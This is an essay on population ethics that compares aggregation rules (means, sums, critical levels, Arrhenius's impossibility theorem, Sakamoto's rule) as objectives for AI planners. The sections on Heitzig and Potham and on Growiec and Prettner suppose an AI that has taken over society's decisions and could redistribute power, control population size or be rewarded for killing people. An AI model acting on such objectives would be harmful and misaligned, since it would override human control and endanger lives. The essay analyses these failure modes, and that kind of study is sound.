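In the formula for a power mean, this choice depends on the division by N. If N people all have a score of c, their power mean is c, whatever the value of p. Without the division, the formula gives

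(N·c^p)^(1/p) = N^(1/p)·c.

If the power mean is calculated without dividing by the number of people, N, ten people at 6 give a value of 600 when p is ½, 60 when p is 1, and 0.6 when p is −1. Adding people raises the value when p is positive, by more as p approaches zero, and lowers it when p is negative, however well they live. Leaving out the division doesn't change the minimum, which never depends on N.

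The negative case is easy to overlook because all these rules agree with the ordinary power mean as long as the population is fixed. For the running example, the harmonic rule without dividing by the number of people is 1 divided by the sum of 1/s, or 0.86. Removing the person at 2 raises it to 1.51, but removing the person at 10 also raises it, to 0.94. Every newcomer adds to the sum of reciprocals and so lowers the result, however high their score, which means the rule has no finite critical level.

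The geometric mean without its Nth root is the product of the scores. Adding a person raises the product if her score is above 1 and lowers it if her score is below 1, so the critical level is one unit of whatever scale the planner uses. A newcomer at 0.5 halves the product, but if the planner had chosen units half the size, she would be at 1 and leave it unchanged.

### An AI objective based on human power

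Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective of this undivided kind. Their AI would try to preserve and increase people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, so it wouldn't need to know what they want. They measure each person's power, I, in bits. Someone who is sure to attain whichever of k goals she chooses has log₂ k bits, so a choice between two goals gives 1 bit and a choice between eight gives 3. Goals she might not attain, or could attain only after a delay, count for less.

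The power of everyone together is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over all the people and ξ is a positive number that sets how much priority the least powerful get. If we write k for someone's effective number of goals, 2^(−ξI) is the same as k^(−ξ). With ξ = 1, P is therefore the logarithm of a harmonic mean of those numbers without the division by N.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions, which come down to the following:

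- P depends only on how much power people have and not on who has it, and it rises smoothly when anyone's power rises.
- People whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which situation is better.
- Adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged.
- Delaying everyone's goals equally doesn't change the ranking.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P.
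- If there is only one person, her power in separate, independent parts of life adds up.

The fifth condition can be replaced by a requirement that no gain to an equally powerful person can outweigh certain losses of power. For example, with ξ = 1, a person at 1 bit contributes ½ to the sum and a person at 0 bits contributes 1, so taking away someone's last bit adds ½. One other person at 1 bit can't make up for this loss, because she reduces the sum by less than ½ however powerful she becomes. Two others can, if each rises above 2 bits. In general, no gain to k other people at 1 bit can make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is 3 people when ξ is 2 and 1,023 when ξ is 10. To protect one person against gains by eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this degree of inequality aversion may look extreme, and defend it by appealing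 to minimal individual rights.

Another inference from the formula, which is not one of the paper's propositions, is that adding anyone with finite power lowers P, because each person contributes a positive amount to the sum. With ξ = 1, one person at 1 bit has a P of 1, while two people at 1 bit have a P of 0. Adding a newborn with 0 bits to the pair lowers P to −1, and adding a newcomer with 10 bits instead lowers it only slightly. This already follows from the conditions, since an all-powerful newcomer leaves P unchanged and P must rise with each person's power. If nobody is left, the sum is zero and P is infinite.

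The danger depends on who stays in the sum. Heitzig and Potham define P over a given set of people, and if the person who dies remains in that set with 0 bits, P falls from 0 to −0.58 instead of rising to 1. An AI that keeps the set fixed therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive. If an engineer recalculated the sum over whoever was alive at each moment, the same formula would reward deaths and penalise births.

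Dividing the sum by N would make P the same for one person at 1 bit as for two people at 1 bit each. But it would break the condition about all-powerful newcomers, since adding such a person to the pair would raise P from 1 to about 1.58. If only the living are counted, it would also again reward removing the weakest person. For example, if one person has 0 bits and another has 2, removing the first raises the divided P from 0.68 to 2.

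Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, when the objective is applied at very large scale. They describe an alternative that first combines each person's power across her lifetime, then combines the results across people. That would keep the losses of the dead in the calculation, but each additional person would still lower the total. Both their paper and an earlier account of the same approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), warn that the AI may redistribute power between people, and call for independent attempts to find ways the objective could fail. A good first test would be to change the number of people in the sum.

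## Correcting for population size

Removing the person at 2 raises the running example's mean from 6 to 7, because the sum falls only from 30 to 28 while the number of people falls from five to four. An obvious correction is to keep dividing by five, in which case the figure falls to 5.6.

On its own, this correction makes the mean behave like the sum, so newcomers with positive scores still raise the figure. If a hundred people at score 1 join the original five, the sum rises to 130 and the figure to 26, although nobody scores more than 10. A planner who wants to avoid this must also leave the newcomers' scores out of the sum.

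### Fixing the list of people

With a fixed roster, the planner lists the five people at the start, gives a score of zero to anyone who dies, and ignores everyone who arrives later. The figure is again an average, taken over those five, so removing any of them who has a positive score lowers it.

The correction fails for negative scores. If the worst-off person were at −2 instead of 2, the mean would be 5.2, and her death would raise it to 5.6. The planner could score the dead at −100 instead, but would then have a reason to keep someone alive at −99. Choosing a score for the dead therefore means deciding how bad a life must be before ending it counts as an improvement.

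The roster also works less well with other aggregation rules. The median still does not change when someone below it dies. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so after the first death a planner maximising it has no reason to help the survivors.

Eventually everyone on the roster will have died, and every option will score zero. Suppose the planner avoids this by redrawing the roster each year to include whoever is alive. Killing the person whose welfare is 2 then lowers the first year's figure to 5.6 but raises the second year's to 7. A planner who adds up the yearly figures is ahead after two years, with 12.6 instead of 12.

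Leaving out newcomers also causes problems. Greaves reports an argument by the philosopher John Broome against the idea that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. We could add the same person at a welfare level of 5 or 100. If each addition is exactly as good as adding nobody, the two are equally good, which is absurd. A planner that counts only a fixed list of people ranks them as equal. Such a planner would even create a thousand people in agony if that raised one listed person's score by 0.01.

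Under necessitarianism, each choice has its own list of the people who will exist whichever option the planner takes. The list therefore depends on which options are available, as in this case, which has the same form as one of Greaves's.

| | Ida | Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 9 |
| Option B | 6 | 1 |
| Option C | 2 | never exists |

If only A and B are available, both people are on the roster, and A wins with a mean of 7 against 3.5. If C, in which Jo is never born, is also available, Jo is no longer on the roster and B wins, because Ida is better off in B. Anyone who wanted B could get it by proposing an option like C, even though nobody would choose that option.

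Other theories count how well a person lives if she exists, but not whether she comes into existence. They minimise total harm, where a person's harm is the gap between her score and the best score she has in any available option. People who never exist suffer no harm. Suppose a couple could have no child, have a child at 8 without giving up anything themselves, or have the same child at 10 by giving up 3 points between them. The total harm is 0, 2 and 3 respectively, so the planner prefers no child. If the last option is removed, the child at 8 suffers no harm, and having her is as good as having no child. It is hard to see why a life at 8 should become regrettable because the parents could have made a sacrifice to raise it to 10. A more serious problem, which Greaves raises, is that the simple version of this approach ranks any two options as equally good if they contain entirely different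 people.

### Creating allies

A fixed roster has another advantage when the scores represent what people want. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* is a forum post about "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The post uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that such an AI should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. It assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, such as the people alive now. Otherwise people, and possibly the AI itself, would have an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to shift the sum in their own favour.

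Suppose a town must build either a park or a library. Alice would gain 1 point more from the park, while Bob and Cal would each gain 1 point more from the library. The sum favours the library by a point. If Alice creates two people who share her tastes, the sum favours the park by a point. If the sum counts only a fixed roster of Alice, Bob and Cal, it still favours the library.

But scoring the dead at zero still leaves Alice a way to win. If Bob and Cal die, they score zero whichever building the town chooses, so only her preference counts. She could also win by changing their minds. To rule out both, the planner would have to record everyone's preferences at the start and keep using them after people die or change their minds. But then the planner would ignore people's new preferences even when they had good reasons for changing their minds.

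### Subtracting a critical level

Another way to limit the reward for numbers is to count newcomers only by how far they exceed some threshold. Under a critical-level rule, the planner subtracts a constant k from each person's score before adding:

V = (s₁ − k) + (s₂ − k) + … + (sₙ − k) = sum − kn.

For a fixed population of n people, V ranks options as the sum does, because subtracting k per person lowers every option's total by the same amount, kn. When the population can change, adding a person raises V if their welfare is above k and lowers it if their welfare is below k, regardless of who else exists. As long as k isn't negative, adding someone with a bad life always lowers V, so a planner who maximises V can't improve a terrible world by adding people who suffer slightly less. A planner who maximises the mean can.

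In the resource model, people share 100 units equally, and a person with c units scores √c − 1. The best population is then 25/(1 + k)², and each person scores 1 + 2k.

| k | Best population | Score each | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1.5 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

A small k reduces total welfare only slightly. With k at 0.25, everyone is 50% better off than under the plain sum, and total welfare falls only from 25 to 24.

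If V counts only living people, the planner can raise it by removing anyone whose welfare is below k. In the running example with k at 3, removing the person at 2 raises V from 15 to 16. Counting lifetime welfare, including that of people who have died, prevents this.

The main cost is a form of the sadistic conclusion. Lives between 0 and k are good for the people who live them but lower V, and enough of them can lower it by more than a life of suffering does. With k at 1.5, one newcomer at −10 lowers V by 11.5, while twelve newcomers at 0.5 lower it by 12. In general, m newcomers with a good score g below k are worse than one newcomer at −b whenever

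m > (b + k)/(k − g).

Greaves describes a dilemma about where to set k. If k is 1.5, ten trillion people at 1.6 outrank ten billion people at 100, which is hardly less repugnant than the original conclusion. If k is 50, the larger population needs much better lives to outrank the smaller one, but the sadistic conclusion becomes much worse. Adding seven people at 40, who have very good lives, then lowers V by 70, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 60.

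Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, points out another drawback of a high critical level. One person exactly at the level ranks above any number of people slightly below it. With k at 50, a single person at 50 and an empty world both rank above ten billion people at 49.

### Letting numbers count for less

In the 1980s, the philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng explored rules that resemble the sum in small populations and the mean in large ones. Greaves gives the general form as

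V = mean × g(n),

where g rises with the number of people, but ever more slowly and never past a ceiling.

One simple choice is g(n) = n/(n + 10). Since the mean times n is the sum, this makes V the sum divided by n + 10. In the running example V is 30/15, or 2, and a newcomer raises it if she scores above 2. She would need to score above 0 under the sum and above 6 under the mean. If there were 200 copies of each of the five people, she would need to score above 5.94, almost the same as under the mean.

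The ceiling on g prevents the repugnant conclusion. Since g never reaches 1, no number of people at 0.1 can produce a V above 0.1. In the resource model, the best population under this rule is five people at about 3.5. This result also depends much less on where zero is set. Changing the score from √c − 1 to √c − 0.1 raises the best population from five people to nine, at about 3.2 each, compared with a rise from 25 to 2,500 under the plain sum.

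These results depend on the 10 in the formula. If the planner adds 1,000 to n instead, the best population with scores of √c − 1 is 24, almost the same as for the sum. But if the planner counts everyone who has ever lived, any constant this small makes almost no difference, and the rule behaves like the mean with a large background population.

The faults of the mean also return, though more weakly in small populations. With ten people at 10, V is 5. Adding one person at −10 lowers it to 4.29, while adding five people at 1 lowers it to 4.2, which is the sadistic conclusion again. Adding ten people at −9 to ten at −10 now lowers V, as it should, but adding a thousand at −9 to a thousand at −10 raises it from −9.90 to −9.45.

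In 1991, the philosopher Theodore Sider showed that a rule can give population size less weight without ever letting an added good life lower a population's value. His rule ranks the positive scores from highest to lowest and divides the second by r, the third by r², and so on, where r is slightly above 1. It ranks negative scores separately, starting with the lowest. If r is 1.1, people with scores of 0.1 can never be worth more than 1.1 in total, however many there are. But the rule gives the best-off people the most weight. Scores of 100 and 20 are worth 118.2, while two scores of 61 are worth 116.5, so the planner prefers the unequal pair despite its lower unweighted total. Sider meant the rule only as a counterexample, and Greaves thinks giving the best off more weight is unacceptable.

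### An exponent for population size

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what an AI would do if it could perform all economically valuable work and had taken over society's main decisions. Even if such an AI cared about human welfare, they argue, the result would depend heavily on how it combined individual welfare, because it could redistribute consumption and control the size of the population. They describe three cases:

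- If it maximises the sum, it creates as many people as it can, with lives barely worth living.
- If it maximises the mean, it prefers a small population, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing".
- If it maximises the welfare of the worst-off person, it redistributes until everyone consumes the same amount.

The claim about the sum is too strong when resources are limited, as we saw in the resource model. The claim about killing assumes that the average excludes the dead.

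Growiec and Prettner then combine the cases in one formula. At each moment, the AI's objective is

N^ν × u((c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ)^(1/μ)),

where N is the number of people, the c's are their levels of consumption, and u turns consumption into welfare. The exponent ν runs from 0, where numbers don't count in their own right, to 1, where they count fully. Lowering μ below 1 gives more priority to people who consume little.

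This formula doesn't quite match the descriptions. When μ is 1, the part in brackets is total consumption, so if ν is 0, two people who consume 5 units each count the same as one person who consumes 10. An AI would then have no preference for a small population. To give it that preference, we have to use average consumption by dividing by N inside the brackets, as with the power means.

With the division, ν gives a sliding scale between the mean and the sum. In the resource model, the planner maximises N^ν(√(100/N) − a).

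| ν | Best population if a = 1 | Best population if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the sum) | 25 people at 1 | 2,500 people at 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 11 people at 2.0 | 1,111 people at 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 3 people at 4.8 | 278 people at 0.5 |
| 0.5 or less | 1 person at 9 | 1 person at 9.9 |

The planner therefore chooses a single person even at ν = 0.5, halfway between the mean and the sum, just as it would if it maximised the mean. Yet any ν above 0 still implies the repugnant conclusion in theory, because N^ν grows without limit as N increases.

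Growiec and Prettner conclude that any settings an AI used would differ from what some people would choose, so many people could end up badly off even if the AI shared human goals in principle. How much people differ is partly an empirical question.

### What British adults chose

Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, asked 115 British adults to act as the planner. In each of 22 rounds, a participant divided a budget between two groups to improve their health, and improvements often cost more in one group than in the other. In twelve rounds, one of the groups didn't exist at first, and the participant decided whether to create it. Participants created it 55 per cent of the time, though six never did and nineteen always did.

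To explain these choices, Allanson and Robson fitted a formula with the same kind of exponent,

W = N^β × (h − τ),

where N is the number of people, h is a power mean of their health, and τ is a critical level. A β of 0 corresponds to average welfare and a β of 1 to total welfare. They report estimates for the 79 participants whose choices the model explained better than chance.

| | Average (β = 0) | In between | Total (β = 1) | All |
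|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critical level | 1.3% | 5.1% | 39.2% | 45.6% |
| Positive critical level | 20.3% | 10.1% | 24.1% | 54.4% |
| All | 21.5% | 15.2% | 63.3% | |

Nearly everyone also gave strong priority to the worse off, so "total" here doesn't mean the plain sum. The median participant's power mean had a p of about −30, which makes it close to the worst-off person's welfare. Suppose one policy results in three people with health of 40, 60 and 50 out of 100, and another adds a fourth person at 10. The sum rises from 150 to 160, but for someone with the median degree of priority, a β of 1 and no critical level, W falls from about 124 to 42. If the choice also included two policies with only two people each, the model predicts that 92 per cent of the 79 participants would choose the three-person policy and nobody would choose the four-person one.

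Allanson and Robson also ask whether adding enough people at a health level of 1 would make the four-person policy the best. For 53 per cent of participants, no number would be enough. The researchers take this to mean that a majority find the repugnant conclusion repugnant, but the formula also commits the other 47 per cent to accepting something like it.

The estimates of the critical level are hard to interpret. The health scale runs from the worst health a participant can imagine, at 0, to the best, at 100, so a neutral life may score well above 0. Among people with a positive critical level, the average was about 19. They may have been refusing to create people with good but mediocre lives, as critical-level theories recommend, or they may have been refusing only when they thought the lives not worth living. The sample is also small, and dropping 36 people whose choices fitted the model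 poorly may have removed some who were following a different principle. Still, the rest disagree enough to make me doubt that one setting of β would satisfy nearly everyone.

### Arrhenius's theorem

Every correction so far has removed one fault and introduced another. Arrhenius (2000) proves in *Future Generations* that no theory can meet every condition on a short list, though each condition seems hard to reject.

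Huemer's three worlds already showed the conflict. A+, which adds the poorer people to A, doesn't seem worse than A, and Z, which shares welfare equally, doesn't seem worse than A+. Yet most of us think Z is worse than A.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out the simplest of Arrhenius's formal theorems on this pattern. It has four conditions, each of which assumes that other things are equal:

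- Quality: some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance Addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality Aversion: take any three levels of welfare and any group at the highest level. There is some larger group at the lowest level such that putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
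- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

For the proof, let a score of 100 be very high and let scores up to 3 be very low.

1. By Quality, there is a population of n people at 100 that is at least as good as any population at 3. Call it the happy population.
2. Raise these n people to 101 and add m people at 1. By Dominance Addition, this mixed population is not worse than the happy one, whatever m is.
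3. By Inequality Aversion, with levels of 101, 2 and 1, we can choose m so that n + m people at 2 are at least as good as the mixed population.
4. By Egalitarian Dominance, n + m people at 3 are better than n + m people at 2.
5. So n + m people at 3 are better than the happy population. But by Quality, the happy population is at least as good as they are.

To satisfy every condition, an optimiser would have to score the people at 3 higher than the happy population and also no higher than it. No formula can do both, so each rule discussed so far must break at least one condition.

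| Condition | Rules that break it |
|---|---|
| Quality | The sum, the sum of square roots, and critical-level rules with k below 3 |
| Dominance Addition | The mean, the median, the minimum, critical-level rules with a positive k, and Hurka and Ng's rules |
| Inequality Aversion | Sider's rule |

None of these rules violates Egalitarian Dominance, which is very hard to deny. Giving up Dominance Addition doesn't solve the problem, though it looks like the easiest condition to give up, since many philosophers reject the similar Mere Addition Principle. Greaves notes that several of Arrhenius's other theorems replace Dominance Addition with a condition against the sadistic conclusion.

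Saying that morality is about more than outcomes doesn't help either, because according to Greaves, Arrhenius proves matching theorems about what we ought to choose without assuming anything about which outcomes are better.

### Accepting a bad implication

The most direct response is to accept the repugnant conclusion. Greaves points out that every existing theorem of this kind includes a condition that rules out that conclusion or something close to it, so accepting it avoids them all. The sum meets all the other conditions. This is a stronger argument for the sum than any attempt to make the conclusion seem less repugnant, because it applies even to people who still find it repugnant.

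Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into an AI system while experts are so uncertain and there is no political consensus. He argues that the problem already arises for ordinary software. A program that allocates doctors' time or laboratory tests affects how long people live, how well they live and whether they have children. Training the program on human choices doesn't help if it still ends up with a complete ranking of outcomes, because that ranking must also break one of the conditions. Combining several theories into a single score doesn't help either.

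### Leaving some options unranked

Eckersley prefers to let the ranking be incomplete, so that some pairs of options are incomparable. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a cycle must be uncertain. If we leave open only whether the happy population is at least as good as the people at 3, the other steps still imply that the people at 3 are better.

A critical range is one way to do this. The planner uses a range of critical levels instead of a single one, and ranks one option above another only if the first does better at every level in the range. Eckersley mentions a related theory of Broome's, in which the neutral level is vague. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10, with one person in the happy population and 99 people added.

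| | Value if k = 0 | Value if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person at 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 person at 101 and 99 at 1 | 200 | −800 |
| 100 people at 2 | 200 | −800 |
| 100 people at 3 | 300 | −700 |

The happy person's world is now incomparable with the other three, but the comparisons among those three are unchanged. The planner leaves exactly two steps of the proof uncertain, the fewest Eckersley's result allows. Dominance Addition holds as worded, because it requires only that the larger population not be *worse*.

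But the planner still has to decide what to do. In the resource model with a = 1, a critical range from 0 to 1.5 rules out only populations below 4 and above 25. Eckersley suggests that a system in this position could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, or look for a clearly better one, though he admits that none of these is ideal.

Treating incomparable options as equally acceptable can also lead the planner to an outcome it wanted to avoid. Starting from one person at 100, it may add 99 people at 1 while raising the first to 101, since the result isn't worse. It may then move everyone to 2, which is at least as good, and then to 3, which is better. Each step is allowed, but by the end no one has an excellent life. To prevent this, the planner would have to compare each new option with its starting point as well as its current position, and even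 then it would find only that the new option and the starting point are incomparable.

Incomparability can also hide harm. With a range from 0 to 6, adding a person at 3 is neither better nor worse than adding nobody. Adding her and taking a point from someone else is also neither better nor worse, because the total change is +2 at one end of the range and −4 at the other. A planner can therefore excuse harming existing people by creating someone whose life is supposed to make no difference.

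Eckersley's other suggestion is to give the system probabilities, so that it might be 70 per cent sure that one option is better. This is a reasonable way to represent doubt, but if the system then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted score, it again has a single number for each option, and the theorem applies to those numbers.

### Dropping an assumption

Some philosophers reject the assumption that the ranking of two options stays the same when other options are available. The assumption doesn't hold in the theories that minimise harm or in necessitarianism, and Greaves reports that some defenders of these theories see that as an advantage. But people can then manipulate the result by proposing extra options, as with Ida and Jo.

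Others reject the assumption that enough small gains can always outweigh a large loss, because an excellent life may be worth more than any number of poor ones. On this view Inequality Aversion fails, since no number of people rising from 1 to 2 could make up for one person falling from 101 to 2. This blocks the proof, but a planner who took the view literally would leave billions of people in poverty to keep one person's life excellent.

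### A rule that avoids both conclusions

Sakamoto's paper presents a rule that seems better, because it avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion and also meets four standard requirements. The rule treats everyone alike, and it counts any gain to one person as an improvement if nobody loses. It never counts a transfer of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one as making things worse, provided their positions aren't reversed. It also responds smoothly to small changes in welfare when the number of people stays the same.

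The value of a population is the sum of two terms:

V = f(Σ g(s)) + G.

The function g either gives priority to the worse off or leaves each score unchanged. The function f rises with the total but never exceeds a ceiling. G is the geometric mean of the scores, or zero if any score is zero or negative.

For example, let g leave scores unchanged and let f be the arctangent, which never reaches 1.571. The running example has a total of 30 and a geometric mean of 5.14, so its value is 1.54 + 5.14, or 6.68. A population in which everyone is at 0.1 can never have a value above about 1.67, however large it is, so the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the sadistic conclusion, because adding people with good lives raises the total and leaves G at zero or above, while adding people with bad lives lowers the total and leaves G at zero.

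The drawback is that adding a single neutral life can remove most of a population's value. If a sixth person joins the five with a score of 0, G falls to zero and V falls from 6.68 to 1.54. Even if the planner then raised the other five to a million each, V would stay below 1.571. A world with only one person, at 1, has a V of 1.79, so it would rank as better than theirs. Sakamoto gives the example of a galactic utopia of trillions of happy people that loses almost all its value when one person at zero joins it, and calls such results unacceptable.

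Another problem with the formula is that once anyone scores zero or below, G stays at zero, so the planner simply maximises the total. Suppose one person at 0 exists whatever the planner does. Adding more than ten trillion people at 0.1 is then better than adding ten billion at 100, just as it is under the sum. Some people have surely had lives that weren't worth living, so in any count that includes them, the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion only in theory.

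Sakamoto proves that these difficulties are not specific to this formula. Suppose we also require that a large enough improvement in everyone else's life can make up for adding someone at zero. Then no rule that responds smoothly to small changes can avoid both conclusions while treating equality as at least as good as inequality. Sakamoto can meet the new requirement by dropping smoothness and putting suffering first, so that the planner considers good lives only to break ties. But then adding one person slightly below zero outweighs any improvement in happy people's lives.

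A further result concerns a broader version of the sadistic conclusion, in which adding a worse group to a population is better than adding a better one. Sakamoto shows that strictly ruling this out is equivalent to separability, and that separability brings back a form of the repugnant conclusion if there is even one population with a critical level:

1. Suppose adding someone at level c to some population leaves its value unchanged. By separability, the same is true of every population.
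2. We can therefore add any number of people at c to a very happy population without changing its value.
3. Sharing welfare equally among them all doesn't make things worse. If we have added enough people, everyone is then barely above c.
4. So for any happy population, some enormous population barely above c is better.

Sakamoto describes a rule with no critical level that meets the four standard requirements and avoids even the broader versions of both conclusions. But it always ranks a smaller population above a larger one, so it counts one person in agony as better than two people in bliss. Sakamoto calls this rule "absolutely" unacceptable and sees two serious candidates left: critical-level rules, which keep separability but accept enormous populations barely above the critical level, and rules that give up separability to avoid accepting such populations.
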